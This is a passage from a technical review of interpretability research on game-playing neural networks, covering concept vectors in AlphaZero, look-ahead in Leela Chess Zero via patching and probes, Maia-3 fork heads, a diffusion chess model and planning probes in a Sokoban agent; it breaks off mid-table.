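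We can now test v on two comparisons that were not used to fit it. For the difference (1, 2, −1), the score is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, so v ranks the preferred line higher. For (−1, 0, 1), the score is −1/2 + 1/6 = −1/3, so v ranks the preferred line lower. The held-out accuracy is 50%, even though v fits both training comparisons perfectly.

Adding (−1, 0, 1) to the training comparisons raises the smallest possible norm to 2. Several vectors have this norm, including (0, 1, 1) and (1/2, 0, 3/2). Of these two, only the first ranks the remaining held-out comparison correctly. Which vector a researcher interprets may therefore depend on the solver. Refitting with a few comparisons left out would show whether the direction is stable.

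Comparisons can also conflict. If one difference is the exact opposite of another, no vector gives both a score of 1. A practical program can allow violations at a cost:

minimise ‖v‖₁ + C Σ ξᵢ such that v·dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

where dᵢ is the i-th difference, ξᵢ is the amount by which v misses the margin, and C sets the price of missing it.

In AlphaZero, the greater danger is a false positive, because with 16,384 numbers to choose from, the solver can almost always satisfy 45 comparisons, whether or not the preferred line has a theme. Only lines from other starting positions can provide evidence of a shared concept. Schut and colleagues ran this test on openings, where they knew which positions belonged together. At layer 19, vectors fitted to search lines from one opening satisfied 99% to 100% of the held-out constraints. However, the published scores cover each vector only on its own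 opening or puzzle theme. If a vector fitted to the French Defence also ranked lines from the Grünfeld correctly, it would represent something much more general than how to play the French.

### Teaching a weaker network

The unlabelled positions produced many candidate vectors, and Schut and colleagues expected some to represent known ideas or to fit only one position. They first filter the candidates by testing whether each can be taught. They search AlphaZero's games for prototypes, which are positions where the candidate vector ranks the preferred line above a rejected one at every depth. They then split the prototypes at random into training and test sets.

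The student is an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that already plays chess but handles these positions badly. Specifically, it is the latest checkpoint whose first choice agrees with AlphaZero's on less than 20% of the prototypes. Training reduces

Σ KL(π_teacher(x), π_student(x))

over the training prototypes x. KL measures how far the student's move probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they are identical. The score is the share of test prototypes on which the two networks put the same move first.

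As a control, other students learn AlphaZero's move probabilities on positions chosen at random from its games. In the published examples, students that learned from the prototypes improved much more on the test prototypes than these controls did. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. They also improved on random positions, so some of what they learned was general.

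This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Both versions of the paper attribute the removal to the 20% rule for choosing the student, but neither separates candidates that had no suitable student from those that a student failed to learn. The removed candidates were therefore not necessarily meaningless, and some may have represented sound ideas that even early checkpoints had already learned.

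If a candidate vector passes, a weaker network can learn something from the positions it selects that carries over to similar positions. But the student receives only positions and move probabilities, not the vector itself, so it may learn several ideas at once, or how to handle one opening that happens to be common among the prototypes. A stricter test would include a control student trained on positions matched to the prototypes for opening, material and difficulty, and would split the prototypes by game instead of at random.

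### Comparing the vector with human games

The second filter tests for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. At layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the human ones. The inputs spanned almost the same number of dimensions, 728 and 730, so differences in the boards alone don't explain the extra variety.

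For each candidate, they then measured how well k directions from each set can rebuild v:

novelty = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The hᵢ come from the human games, the aᵢ come from AlphaZero's games, and β and γ are the best weights. The score is positive if AlphaZero's directions leave a smaller error than the human ones. A candidate passes if its score is positive for every k tried. This filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had survived the first one, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

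The test compares vectors with the activations that human games produce inside AlphaZero, so it measures how that network represents players' ideas, not what players know. A familiar idea could pass because it is more common in AlphaZero's games than in human games. The vectors may also have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to positions from AlphaZero's games. Fitting vectors to human games by the same method would show how large that advantage is. Random vectors would be another useful baseline, because directions from human games and from AlphaZero's games should rebuild them about equally well.

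Schut and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that novelty is partly subjective, since a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones such as a material sacrifice. The filters leave a shortlist of concepts, and the researchers used their study with grandmasters to test whether people could learn from it.

### A dictionary of differences

The optimisation produces one vector for one set of comparisons. Poupart instead trains a single sparse autoencoder on many pairs of lines from Leela, hoping to collect many planning concepts at once. Each input joins the activation at the starting position s₀ to one from later in a line:

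h⁺ = [h(s₀); h(s⁺ₜ)]

h⁻ = [h(s₀); h(s⁻ₜ)]

The dictionary has two groups of features, c for what the lines have in common and d for what distinguishes them. Besides the usual penalties for poor reconstruction and too many active features, training reduces the average of

‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The first term makes the common features take the same values in both lines. The second penalises any d-feature that is active in both. Poupart also trains the c-features to rebuild the starting position on their own, and adds a small classifier that has to tell from the d-features whether a position came from the better or the worse line.

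This design suits concepts that are present in one line and absent from the other better than concepts that differ in degree. If White gains a lot of space in one line and a little in the other, a d-feature for space is penalized because it is active in both, and a c-feature is penalized because its values differ. Schut and colleagues' inequality handles this case easily because it only requires one score to be higher than the other.

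These lines are also weaker evidence of planning than AlphaZero's. Poupart built them from the network's outputs without a tree search, and sampled the worse lines from the moves left after removing the best one. The better lines therefore reflect the network's initial estimate of good play, and the worse ones may include moves that no strong player would consider.

The dictionary has 2,048 features, of which about 73 are active at a time, and it explains 81% of the variation in the activations. To check the division into c and d, Poupart trained a new classifier on each group to identify the better line:

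| Features used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (c) | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Distinguishing (d) | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

According to the paper's text, the classifier does better with the c-features, but the figures in its table show that it does better with the d-features. The design should produce this order, but the margin is small. Guessing would give a precision of 0.5 with equal numbers of better and worse positions. Compared with the c-features, which are trained to be identical in both lines, the d-features carry only slightly more information about which line is better.

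Evidence about individual features is mostly qualitative. Poupart describes one feature that seems to concern protecting pieces and another that seems to concern rook threats, based on hand-picked examples from the 16 positions where each was most active. Other features respond mainly to a single square, such as a1, or to one particular line, so they are more like lookup table entries than concepts. Even a clean d-feature may describe an incidental difference between two boards, such as a knight on e5 instead of d2. Measuring precision and recall on new pairs of lines would better test the names given to features, especially if the same pieces move in both lines but only one plan works.

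### Measuring the change from move to move

Cao and colleagues also look beyond single positions, but they measure the change between consecutive moves of one game instead of the difference between two lines. They divide illegal Othello moves into three classes: a disc placed on an occupied square, a disc that traps none of the opponent's discs, and a move that only the opponent could legally make. Their basic measure is the distance between Othello-GPT's activations at consecutive moves,

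dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

Because typical distances vary during a game, they compare each one with the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ for the same move number in 2,000 legal games:

gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

Because of the minus sign, unusually short steps score high. If the usual distance is 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a step of 7 scores 1.5. The final score is proportional to how much higher g is, on average, over the four steps starting at the suspect move than over the four steps before it.

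The test games have good controls. Cao and colleagues take a legal game and replace one move with either an illegal move or a different legal one, leaving the other moves unchanged. A detector that responded only to the substitution, or to later moves that no longer fit the board, would also respond to the legal replacements.

The score ranks illegal moves above legal ones 68% of the time. The rate is 76% for illegal moves that trap nothing and 60% for moves onto occupied squares. At the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, 37% of the legal controls in the main test set count as violations. A supervised linear probe on the activation at a single move does much better, at 94%.

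So reading changes in activations isn't necessarily better than reading single positions, even for rules about how a game develops. But the comparison is uneven, because the probe learns from labels and uses all 512 numbers in the activation. The distance needs no examples of illegal moves, but it discards the direction of the change. A probe trained on zₜ − zₜ₋₁ would allow a fairer comparison.

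The distance may also reflect how many discs a move turns over, rather than whether it is legal. A move that traps nothing turns over no discs, so the network may have less of its board representation to update. If so, legal moves that turn over one disc should score higher than those that turn over six. Cao and colleagues establish a correlation and leave causal tests to future work. Their way of building controls would be useful in chess too, where search lines usually differ by several moves at once.

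### A vector that only means "winning"

The preferred line is normally better than the rejected one, so a vector that separates them may encode that one side is winning rather than a particular plan. The encoded quantity could most obviously be material or the overall evaluation, since McGrath and colleagues could read many such quantities from AlphaZero's activations.

The three-number example shows how this could happen. Suppose the first number tracks White's material and the third tracks a knight's grip on a central square. In both training comparisons the preferred line wins material, and the solution (1/2, 0, 1/6) gives material three times the weight of the knight's grip. In the comparison it gets wrong, (−1, 0, 1), White sacrifices a pawn for the square in the preferred line. A vector for the knight plan should rank that line higher, but this one ranks it lower because it gives more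 weight to the lost pawn.

Requiring a value gap of at least 0.20, the usual safeguard against arbitrary choices, makes the problem worse. It removes pairs of lines that are about equally good, which are the pairs where a difference in plan could appear without a difference in value. A researcher could look for two sound lines with equal material and nearly equal values but different aims, such as an attack on the king and a queenside pawn advance. Someone would then have to sort the lines by aim, so the method would be less independent of human labels.

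Using every ply offers some protection against directions that simply follow AlphaZero's value output. That output is always from the perspective of the side to move. If the preferred line is better for White, the value should be higher than in the rejected line when White is to move and lower when Black is. A direction that follows the value would therefore fail about half the comparisons with White's alternatives. It would pass them all if the researcher used only the plies with White to move, as the method does when looking for concepts that concern one player.

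Positions paired by depth can still differ in ways unrelated to the intended pattern. The search visits a rejected line less often, so its later moves are based on fewer evaluations and may be poor for both sides. A vector could then separate well-searched moves from poorly searched ones. Running a fresh search at each step of the rejected line would give both sides sensible moves after the initial choice. Exchanges can also create an unintended difference, because one line may trade queens and reach an endgame while the other remains in the middlegame.

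The most direct check is to fit one direction to AlphaZero's value and another to material, and measure how many held-out comparisons each gets right. The better result is the floor that the concept vector has to beat. The researcher can also remove the value direction u from v,

v′ = v − (v·u / ‖u‖²)u

and test whether v′ still ranks the lines. Finally, the vector should do worse on positions where the proposed plan makes no sense. A direction for "winning" should work in almost any position, whereas one for a queenside pawn advance should lose its accuracy when there are no queenside pawns left to push.

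## Detecting future moves inside a single forward pass

Comparing lines of play requires a search to produce them. But if the policy, without any search, sacrifices a knight because it leads to checkmate two plies later, its activations for the current position may already represent the mate. Jenner and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero for look-ahead, meaning computation inside the network that represents later moves and uses them to choose the current one. The rival explanation is that the policy has memorised many tactical patterns and the moves that go with them.

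### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Leela can probably play many positions well without look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected positions where simple rules were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning first move and a recorded principal variation. They then filtered them with a much smaller Leela network, which has 390,000 weights. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and the full network gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because nobody could predict the third ply if the second was uncertain. About 22,500 puzzles passed.

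The filtered puzzles differ from ordinary chess positions in that they are hard and the opponent's reply is obvious. Leela also solves all of them, so the set leaves out positions where the network represents a winning line but its last layers override it. Sacrifices are unusually common too. In 83% of the puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece.

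In the puzzle with the sacrifice on g6, White plays Ng6, a pawn takes the knight, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. To locate the information behind Ng6, the researchers needed an altered board that was nearly identical but on which the move fails. For each puzzle they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept a candidate if it met three conditions:

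- The full network's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
- The small network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2.
- The position does not become much better for the player to move, since a new winning move could replace the old one for unrelated reasons.

From the remaining candidates, they chose the one that changed the small network's move probabilities least, so the alteration matters for a reason the small network does not detect. In the Ng6 puzzle, the altered square is h6, where a piece would probably block the rook's path to the king.

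### Patching one square at a time

The researchers run Leela on the original board, replace the numbers for one square at one layer with those from the altered board, and let the forward pass continue. They measure the damage by the fall in the log odds of the correct move,

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. Log odds allow comparisons between puzzles with different starting probabilities. A fall of 1.88, for example, takes a move from 50% to 13%, or from 90% to 58%.

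In the Ng6 puzzle, patching h6 in the early layers does the most damage, as expected, because the two boards differ there. In the last layers, g6 matters most because the network computes the score for Ng6 from the squares where the knight starts and lands. In the middle layers, the most important square is h4, which is empty on both boards. Any difference in its activations must therefore have come from computation in earlier layers, and that difference affects whether Leela plays Ng6, even though the knight doesn't land on h4.

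The pattern holds across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the square where the third ply lands lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most influential of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first ply's landing square. Patching that square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, even though it had the largest effect of about 61 squares.

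The opponent's reply doesn't have a similar effect when it lands on a square of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network might not make the first move look worse. The squares where pieces start also matter much less than the squares where they land, and the researchers don't know why.

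### The heads that connect the squares

If h4 contains information about the mate, that information has to reach g6 before it can raise the score for Ng6. Attention heads carry information between squares, so they are the natural route. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn. Patching one head in layer 12, L12H12, had a much larger average effect than patching any other.

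Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of receiving and sending squares. In L12H12, the weight that carries information from the third ply's landing square to the first ply's is the largest in 29.8% of the puzzles. Setting this weight to zero lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together has a much smaller effect. The head's location in layer 12 also fits the patching results, in which the third ply's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first ply's square matters most after layer 12. But in most puzzles, removing the weight lowers the log odds by less than 1.5, so Leela must often have other ways of computing the same move.

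L12H12 behaves differently in the 17% of puzzles where the reply lands on another square. In these puzzles, removing the one weight does less damage than removing the other 4,095. The other effects that Jenner and colleagues measured are also weaker, though mostly similar. The head may therefore be specialised for sacrifices, or for something that often accompanies them.

Another experiment examined what happens after the third ply. Many of Leela's attention heads have patterns that match the moves of a particular piece. By inspecting examples, the researchers identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads. If the third ply puts a rook on h4, rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked everything the rook heads carry out of h4, except to the rook's starting square. They left that path open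 so that the network could still represent the move itself. They used only puzzles whose solutions continue beyond the third ply, which excludes the Ng6 puzzle. In 60% of those puzzles, blocking the heads for the relevant piece lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

### Probing for the third ply

The interventions show that the third ply's square matters, but not that its activations specify a move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to name the square where the third ply lands. They gave it t₁, the first ply's landing square, which anyone can read from Leela's policy. Apart from a learned constant, the probability it gives to square y is

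P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y [(U h_y) · (V h_t₁)]

where h_y is the activation on square y, U and V are learned matrices, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. This copies the way an attention head computes its weights. In the Ng6 puzzle, the probe compares the activation on g6 with the activation on every square and should give h4 the highest score. A separate probe takes h4 and predicts that the moving piece comes from d4.

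The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. After layer 12, the probe identified the third ply's landing square 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Training clearly made the answer much easier to read. But 15% is still far above the 1.6% expected from choosing one of 64 squares at random, even though the random network contains no knowledge of chess. Some of the answer must therefore be available from the board and the first move alone.

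### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025) extended these experiments on the same Leela network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorting the puzzles by which plies land on the same square. The squares are numbered in the order that pieces first land on them, and each ply gets the number of its square. The Ng6 puzzle is a 112, because the first two plies land on g6 and the third on h4. If all three plies land on different squares, the line is a 123.

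L12H12 matters mainly in puzzles with the 112 pattern, where the opponent captures a piece and the solver continues elsewhere. Patching it in these puzzles lowers the log odds by 0.73. No single head has a strong effect in puzzles with the 122 or 123 pattern, and two heads in layer 11 matter more when all three plies land on one square. Averages over all the puzzles hide these large differences and mostly reflect the 112 pattern.

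In five-ply puzzles, patching the fifth ply's square has a strong effect in the set 11223, a moderate one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. Cruz noticed that the last three digits predict the size of the effect. In 11223, the last three plies repeat the pattern of a 112 puzzle, in which two plies land on one square and the next lands on a new one. L12H12 also responds to this pattern later in a line, carrying information back from the fifth ply's square. This makes it more general than a mechanism learned separately for each point in a line. Another head in the same layer, L12H17, appears to play a similar role in longer lines and to respond more strongly when the line does not end in checkmate.

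Cruz also trained probes for more distant plies. Accuracy fell with distance, but even for the seventh ply it remained above the level reached with a random network. Cruz describes this as looking "up to seven moves ahead", but these are plies counted from the first move, so the seventh is the solver's fourth move. The dataset for these lines is much smaller, with about 2,200 puzzles.

To test whether Leela represents more than one line, Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, A and B, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the square where line B's third ply lands often raised the odds of line A's first move, and vice versa, so the activations contain information about how both lines continue. This doesn't establish that Leela compares them. When two moves share nearly all the probability, lowering one move's score raises the odds of the other,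 even if the network computed the two scores independently.

### When a later move shares a square with the first

A probe for future moves can succeed by detecting only the current move. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, a probe could predict the reply's landing square with 83% accuracy by always giving the landing square of the first move. It would need no information about the opponent's options, because the policy already has to represent where its own move lands.

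The same leak affects the third ply. In the fork on c7, the third ply, Nxa8, starts on c7, where the first ply ended. A probe that has to find both squares of the third ply can therefore get one of them by locating the landing square of the move the network is about to play. A recapture causes the same problem for a probe that predicts landing squares, because the first and third plies can land on the same square.

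Cruz's sorting removes some of this overlap. The longest lines used for the probes have the pattern 1123456, so the third, fifth and seventh plies all land on squares that no earlier ply has used, and a probe can't find them by copying the first ply's square. But some of these moves may still be easy to guess. After White sacrifices a knight beside the king, for example, a rook check on an open file is a likely third ply if it's available, and a simple classifier given the board and the first move could learn to pick it. Comparing the probe with one on a random network doesn't measure how well such guesses work, because random layers may scramble the information the classifier would need.

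### A better control from an image model

Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They further trained a general image-editing model on chess puzzles. The model receives a picture of a board and marks in blue the square the piece should leave and in red the square where it should land. It is a diffusion model, so it produces the picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. In its chess training, it learned to draw only the next move, never the continuation.

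The researchers trained a probe on each square's activations to score whether the square belonged to a given later move. For the opponent's reply they left out both squares of the first ply, and for the third ply they left out the squares of the first two. In the fork on c7, this would exclude c7 when probing for the third ply and leave a8, so the probe would have to find the square of the captured rook.

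They trained the probes on 20,000 puzzles that the image model had not seen in training, used 1,834 others to choose the settings, and tested the chosen probes once on a further 3,679. The score is average precision, which is higher when the probe ranks the correct squares nearer the top. If a move has two correct squares and the probe ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so the average is 75%.

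The most useful baseline gives the same kind of probe a description of the board and the true first move of the solution, but no access to the trained network. It measures how well the probe can predict later moves from that information alone.

| Input to the probe | Reply, average precision | Third ply, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Board description | 32.1% | 38.0% |
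| Board description and true first move | 40.9% | 41.4% |
| Image model before chess training | 39.2% | 39.0% |
| Image model after chess training | 47.8% | 47.1% |

Probes on the trained model predict the opponent's reply 45 points better than chance, but only 7 points better than a baseline that uses the board and first move. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is 6.0 to 7.9 points, so it is unlikely to be noise. For the third ply, the gain is 5.7 points. The probes do best halfway through the network, and they already work at the first denoising step, which is a single forward pass.

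The baseline is demanding in one respect, because it includes the correct first move. With full sampling, the image model found that move in only about 32% of test puzzles. Splitting the probe's results by whether the model found the move would show whether the extra information appears mainly in puzzles the model solves, as we would expect if it looks ahead.

In another respect, the baseline may be too weak. It applies a linear classifier to raw piece positions, while the trained model has passed the board through many nonlinear layers. Some of the gain could come from better board-state features, such as which pieces lack a defender. A stricter baseline would add maps of attacked and defended squares. Razlighi and colleagues also didn't intervene on the directions their probes found, so they tested whether future moves can be decoded from the model, but not whether the model uses that information.

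A comparable baseline for Leela would show how much of the 92% depends on the network's own computation. The puzzles have forced lines and obvious replies, so a classifier given the board and first move might do quite well. This doesn't affect the patching and ablation results, which measure changes in Leela's choice of move.

### A knight fork in the middle layers of Maia-3

Leela's puzzles contain many kinds of tactic, but Litman's *Fork around and find out part 2* follows only one, the knight fork of king and queen, through the smallest version of Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. Litman used the logit lens, which feeds the activations from a middle layer directly into the part of the network that normally turns the last layer into moves. This gives every move a score, or logit, as if the network ended at that middle layer. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training. But it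 finds only information stored in the form that the output part uses, so a low score at an early layer doesn't show that information about the fork is absent.

In 92% of the positions, the fork's score first passed a fixed threshold after the attention step of layer 5, counting from 0. Only 18% of the second-best moves did so there, which suggests that layer 5 is not simply where every good move receives its score. Litman then removed the queen, or relocated the king, while keeping the same knight move:

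| Knight move | Attacks the queen | Does not attack the queen |
|---|---|---|
| Gives check | 92% | about 70% |
| Does not give check | 32% | 6% |

This jump remains in about 70% of positions when there is no queen to win, so the check accounts for much of it. Litman also found that in most layers, the fork's score was close to the sum of the separate contributions of the check and the attack on the queen. It exceeded that sum only near the output, by about 1.5 logits. The network could produce these results without representing the later capture.

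Litman's test could not establish whether head 5 in layer 5 detects forks or knight moves in general. Removing the head's output stopped the fork from being the network's top move in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 for any other head in that layer. But the correct answer in every test position was a knight move, so a head for knight moves would have produced the same result.

Litman's next post, *Fork around and find out part 3*, tested the head on pawn moves that fork the king and queen. In 250 positions, removing the head changed the pawn move's score by only 0.10 on average, compared with a fall of about 2.8 for knight forks. Removing it also lowers the scores of good knight moves that fork nothing and raises the scores of bad ones, especially those that attack nothing, which gain 0.78. Litman now describes the head as a "knight move auditor". This correction came from testing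 the same tactic with a different piece, a control that any claim about a fork detector should include.

### Deeper layers at higher ratings

Maia-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can ask the same network to imitate a weak or a strong player without changing its weights. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used a version with 23 million weights and raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. At each rating Litman removed every attention head in turn and recorded the absolute change in the fork's score. These changes give an average depth,

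depth = Σ ℓ·m_ℓ / Σ m_ℓ

where ℓ is the number of a layer and m_ℓ is the total change caused by removing its heads one at a time. Suppose the heads in layer 2 account for a change of 3 and those in layer 5 for a change of 1. The average depth is (2 × 3 + 5 × 1) / 4 = 2.75. If layer 5's contribution rises to 3 while layer 2's stays the same, the depth becomes 3.5.

Something similar happens in Maia-3. On the 368 positions where a knight fork was the top move at every rating, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers, rising at all 18 steps. The effect of a head in layer 2 stayed roughly constant, while the effects of heads in layers 5 and 7 grew to between four and eight times their original size. Forks by pawns, bishops and rooks also moved deeper, by 0.52 to 0.55 layers.

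Greater confidence in good moves doesn't fully explain the shift. Knight blunders became less likely as the rating rose, yet their average depth still increased by 0.32 layers. Forks also reached 75% of their final score later at higher ratings when measured with the logit lens, which involves no ablation.

Higher ratings bring more specialised heads into use, but Litman's experiment gives no evidence that these heads look further ahead. Litman notes that human experts plan further ahead than weaker players. If the network's shift to deeper layers also came from following longer lines, it should be larger for puzzles with longer solutions. Litman measured how much further each puzzle's solution shifted than the network's best other move. The difference was 0.154 layers for mate in one, 0.098 for mate in two and 0.115 for mate in three, with overlapping confidence intervals. For sacrifices,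 whose benefit often comes several plies later, it was indistinguishable from zero.

### Could memorised shapes explain the results?

Suppose Leela has learned a pattern in which a knight can reach g6, a pawn must capture the knight and so open a file, and a rook can use that file to attack the king. Leela would then favour Ng6 when it recognised the pattern, without calculating what follows. h4 could still matter, because the rook's access to it would be part of the pattern. L12H12 could carry that information to g6, and a probe could learn that the rook belongs on h4 in this pattern. The main patching result, the single attention weight and the 92% probe are therefore all compatible with Leela having memorised a sufficiently detailed pattern.

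Razlighi and colleagues found strong evidence that their image model does not just recall whole positions, which is the simplest version of this explanation. After training on three million puzzles, the model found the next move in 56.0% of held-out puzzles, while copying the move from the most similar training position was right in 18.6%. In puzzles where the nearest training position differed on at least 13 squares, the model was right 50.4% of the time and copying was right 8.7% of the time.

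The researchers also removed one piece, or moved it to a neighbouring square, without touching the squares of the original move. The model kept that move on 82.3% of boards where it remained best, and on 35.3% of boards where another move became clearly best. For a method that copied from similar positions, the two rates differed by only 4.1 percentage points. In one puzzle, the model originally chose the rook sacrifice Rxh6+. After the researchers added a white bishop on c3, which guards h8, it switched to the new mate in one, Qh8#.

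This is stronger evidence against simple copying than against a large stock of learned local shapes. A network could learn "a queen protected next to a trapped king gives mate" and apply it to millions of unfamiliar boards. Adding the bishop would complete that shape. The comparison with Leela's smaller network is similarly inconclusive. That network has less than half a percent of the full network's weights, so it may fail the puzzles because it has learned fewer shapes, not because it lacks look-ahead.

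The piece-movement heads are harder to explain this way. The rook heads have attention patterns that resemble rook moves across the whole board, and blocking their output from one particular square makes the network worse at choosing an earlier move, even though the rook has not yet reached that square. This looks more like applying general knowledge of rooks to an imagined rook than like recognising a complete shape. Cruz's finding that L12H12 responds to the same pattern at different points in a line also suggests a reusable mechanism. The network could still be recognising shapes built from reusable parts, and Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

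Razlighi and colleagues also sorted 10,000 puzzles by how deeply Stockfish had to search before it chose the right move. On the 462 puzzles that needed a depth of at least six, the image model found the first move 38.3% of the time in a single denoising step. A simple rule that played a mate if there was one, otherwise the best capture, otherwise a check, found it 20.6% of the time, so the model must use something better than these one-ply rules. Yet the model's accuracy fell only from 48.0% at depths of two or three to 39.3% at depths of ten or more. A network that calculated a fixed number of plies would probably show a sharper decline, although the depth Stockfish needs is only a rough measure of a tactic's length.

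### Why this is not yet evidence of search

A general search tries several moves for each side, evaluates the positions they lead to, and uses those values to choose between the first moves. Jenner and colleagues found evidence that Leela represents part of one good line. They did not test whether it compares several lines, and they do not claim to know what algorithm it uses. In puzzles with two solutions, Cruz found traces of both continuations in the network, but found no step that evaluates and compares them.

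Evidence that Leela checks the opponent's replies, as a search must, is particularly weak. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found a large direct effect from patching the destination square of an opponent's move when no other move shared that square. Cruz's probes could recover information about these moves, so the information may be present in a form that patching one square does not disturb. The choice of puzzles could also hide an effect, because the filter kept only those where even the small network found the reply. A better test would use puzzles with one difficult defence and compare each with a nearly identical position where that defence fails.

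Razlighi and colleagues trained a video model to draw several plies of a line in sequence. It is the only system here that draws the opponent's reply, and it handles refutations badly. After a correct first move, 51.4% of the replies it drew were Stockfish's top choice. After a wrong first move, only 28.6% were, and the drawn reply left the player's chance of winning 35.9 percentage points higher than the best reply would have. A search that checked the opponent's best replies would find the refutation and reject the move, but the video model tends to draw a continuation in which its mistake works. Leela may behave differently, but its probing and patching results come from puzzles it solves, where the right move works even against the best reply, so they don't show how it handles a refutation.

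Cruz proposes testing Leela on positions unlike those in its training data, or on chess with slightly altered rules. Sound look-ahead should still work when familiar pieces form an unfamiliar pattern, whereas relying on memorised patterns should fail or produce the wrong move. The network would have to be able to detect the altered rules from its input, since otherwise even a perfect internal search would use the wrong rules.

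## Reading whole plans in Sokoban agents

The chess evidence covers only a few plies of mostly forced lines, and it doesn't show what algorithm the network uses to find them. Researchers have learned more about a much smaller network that plays Sokoban. They can read off the route it will push each box along, often dozens of moves ahead, and they can change that route. They can also trace in the weights how the network extends a route from one square to the next.

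### The puzzle and the agent

In these experiments, a Sokoban level is an 8×8 grid of floor and walls with four boxes and four targets. The agent moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping onto its square. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent receives a reward for each box it puts on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

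The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by trial and error and is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it neither a program that predicts the result of a move nor a search procedure like AlphaZero's. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether such an agent could learn to plan anyway. Their agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels of the kind it had trained on.

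The agent has three layers, and each stores 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these 32 numbers taken across the whole grid, so it works like a map of the board. Before each move, the agent runs through all its layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

Sokoban has no opponent and no randomness, so everything that happens in a level follows from the agent's moves. A researcher can let the agent finish a level and then label every earlier position with what the agent went on to do. The researcher can also watch a plan form by reading the activations after each tick. Making the agent wait at the start of a level gives it three extra ticks per step. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate by 4.7%.

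### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues gave each square two labels at every step. The box label is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square. The agent label is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Each label can also be "never".

In this small level, blank squares are floor and walls surround the grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
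|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | | | |
| Row 2 | agent | box | | | |
| Row 3 | wall | wall | wall | wall | |
| Row 4 | wall | wall | wall | wall | target |

The agent can solve it in seven moves. It pushes the box right three times, walks up and right to get above it, and pushes it down twice. With squares written as (row, column), the labels at the start are:

| Square | Box label | Agent label |
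|---|---|---|
| (2,2), (2,3), (2,4) | right | from the left |
| (1,4) | never | from below |
| (1,5) | never | from the left |
| (2,5), (3,5) | down | from above |
| All others | never | never |

Following the box labels from the box gives its whole route. After the first push, both labels on (2,2) become "never", because the labels describe only future moves.

These labels depend on the agent's behavior as well as the position, whereas the bishop pair depends only on the position. Two agents that solve the same level differently produce different labels, and if an agent jams a box in a corner, its labels mark the path to that corner. A probe that predicts these labels therefore predicts what this particular agent will do, while the chess probes for future moves used the recorded solutions of puzzles.

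### Reading the labels from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The smaller probe predicts a square's label from the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, and it uses the same 160 weights for every square. The larger probe also receives the numbers for the eight surrounding squares. For comparison, the researchers trained probes of both sizes on the raw board.

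Because most squares have the label "never", the researchers used the macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the five possible labels and gives each equal weight. Averaging their published scores for the separate labels gives:

| Probe input | Agent label, one square | Agent label, 3×3 squares | Box label, one square | Box label, 3×3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
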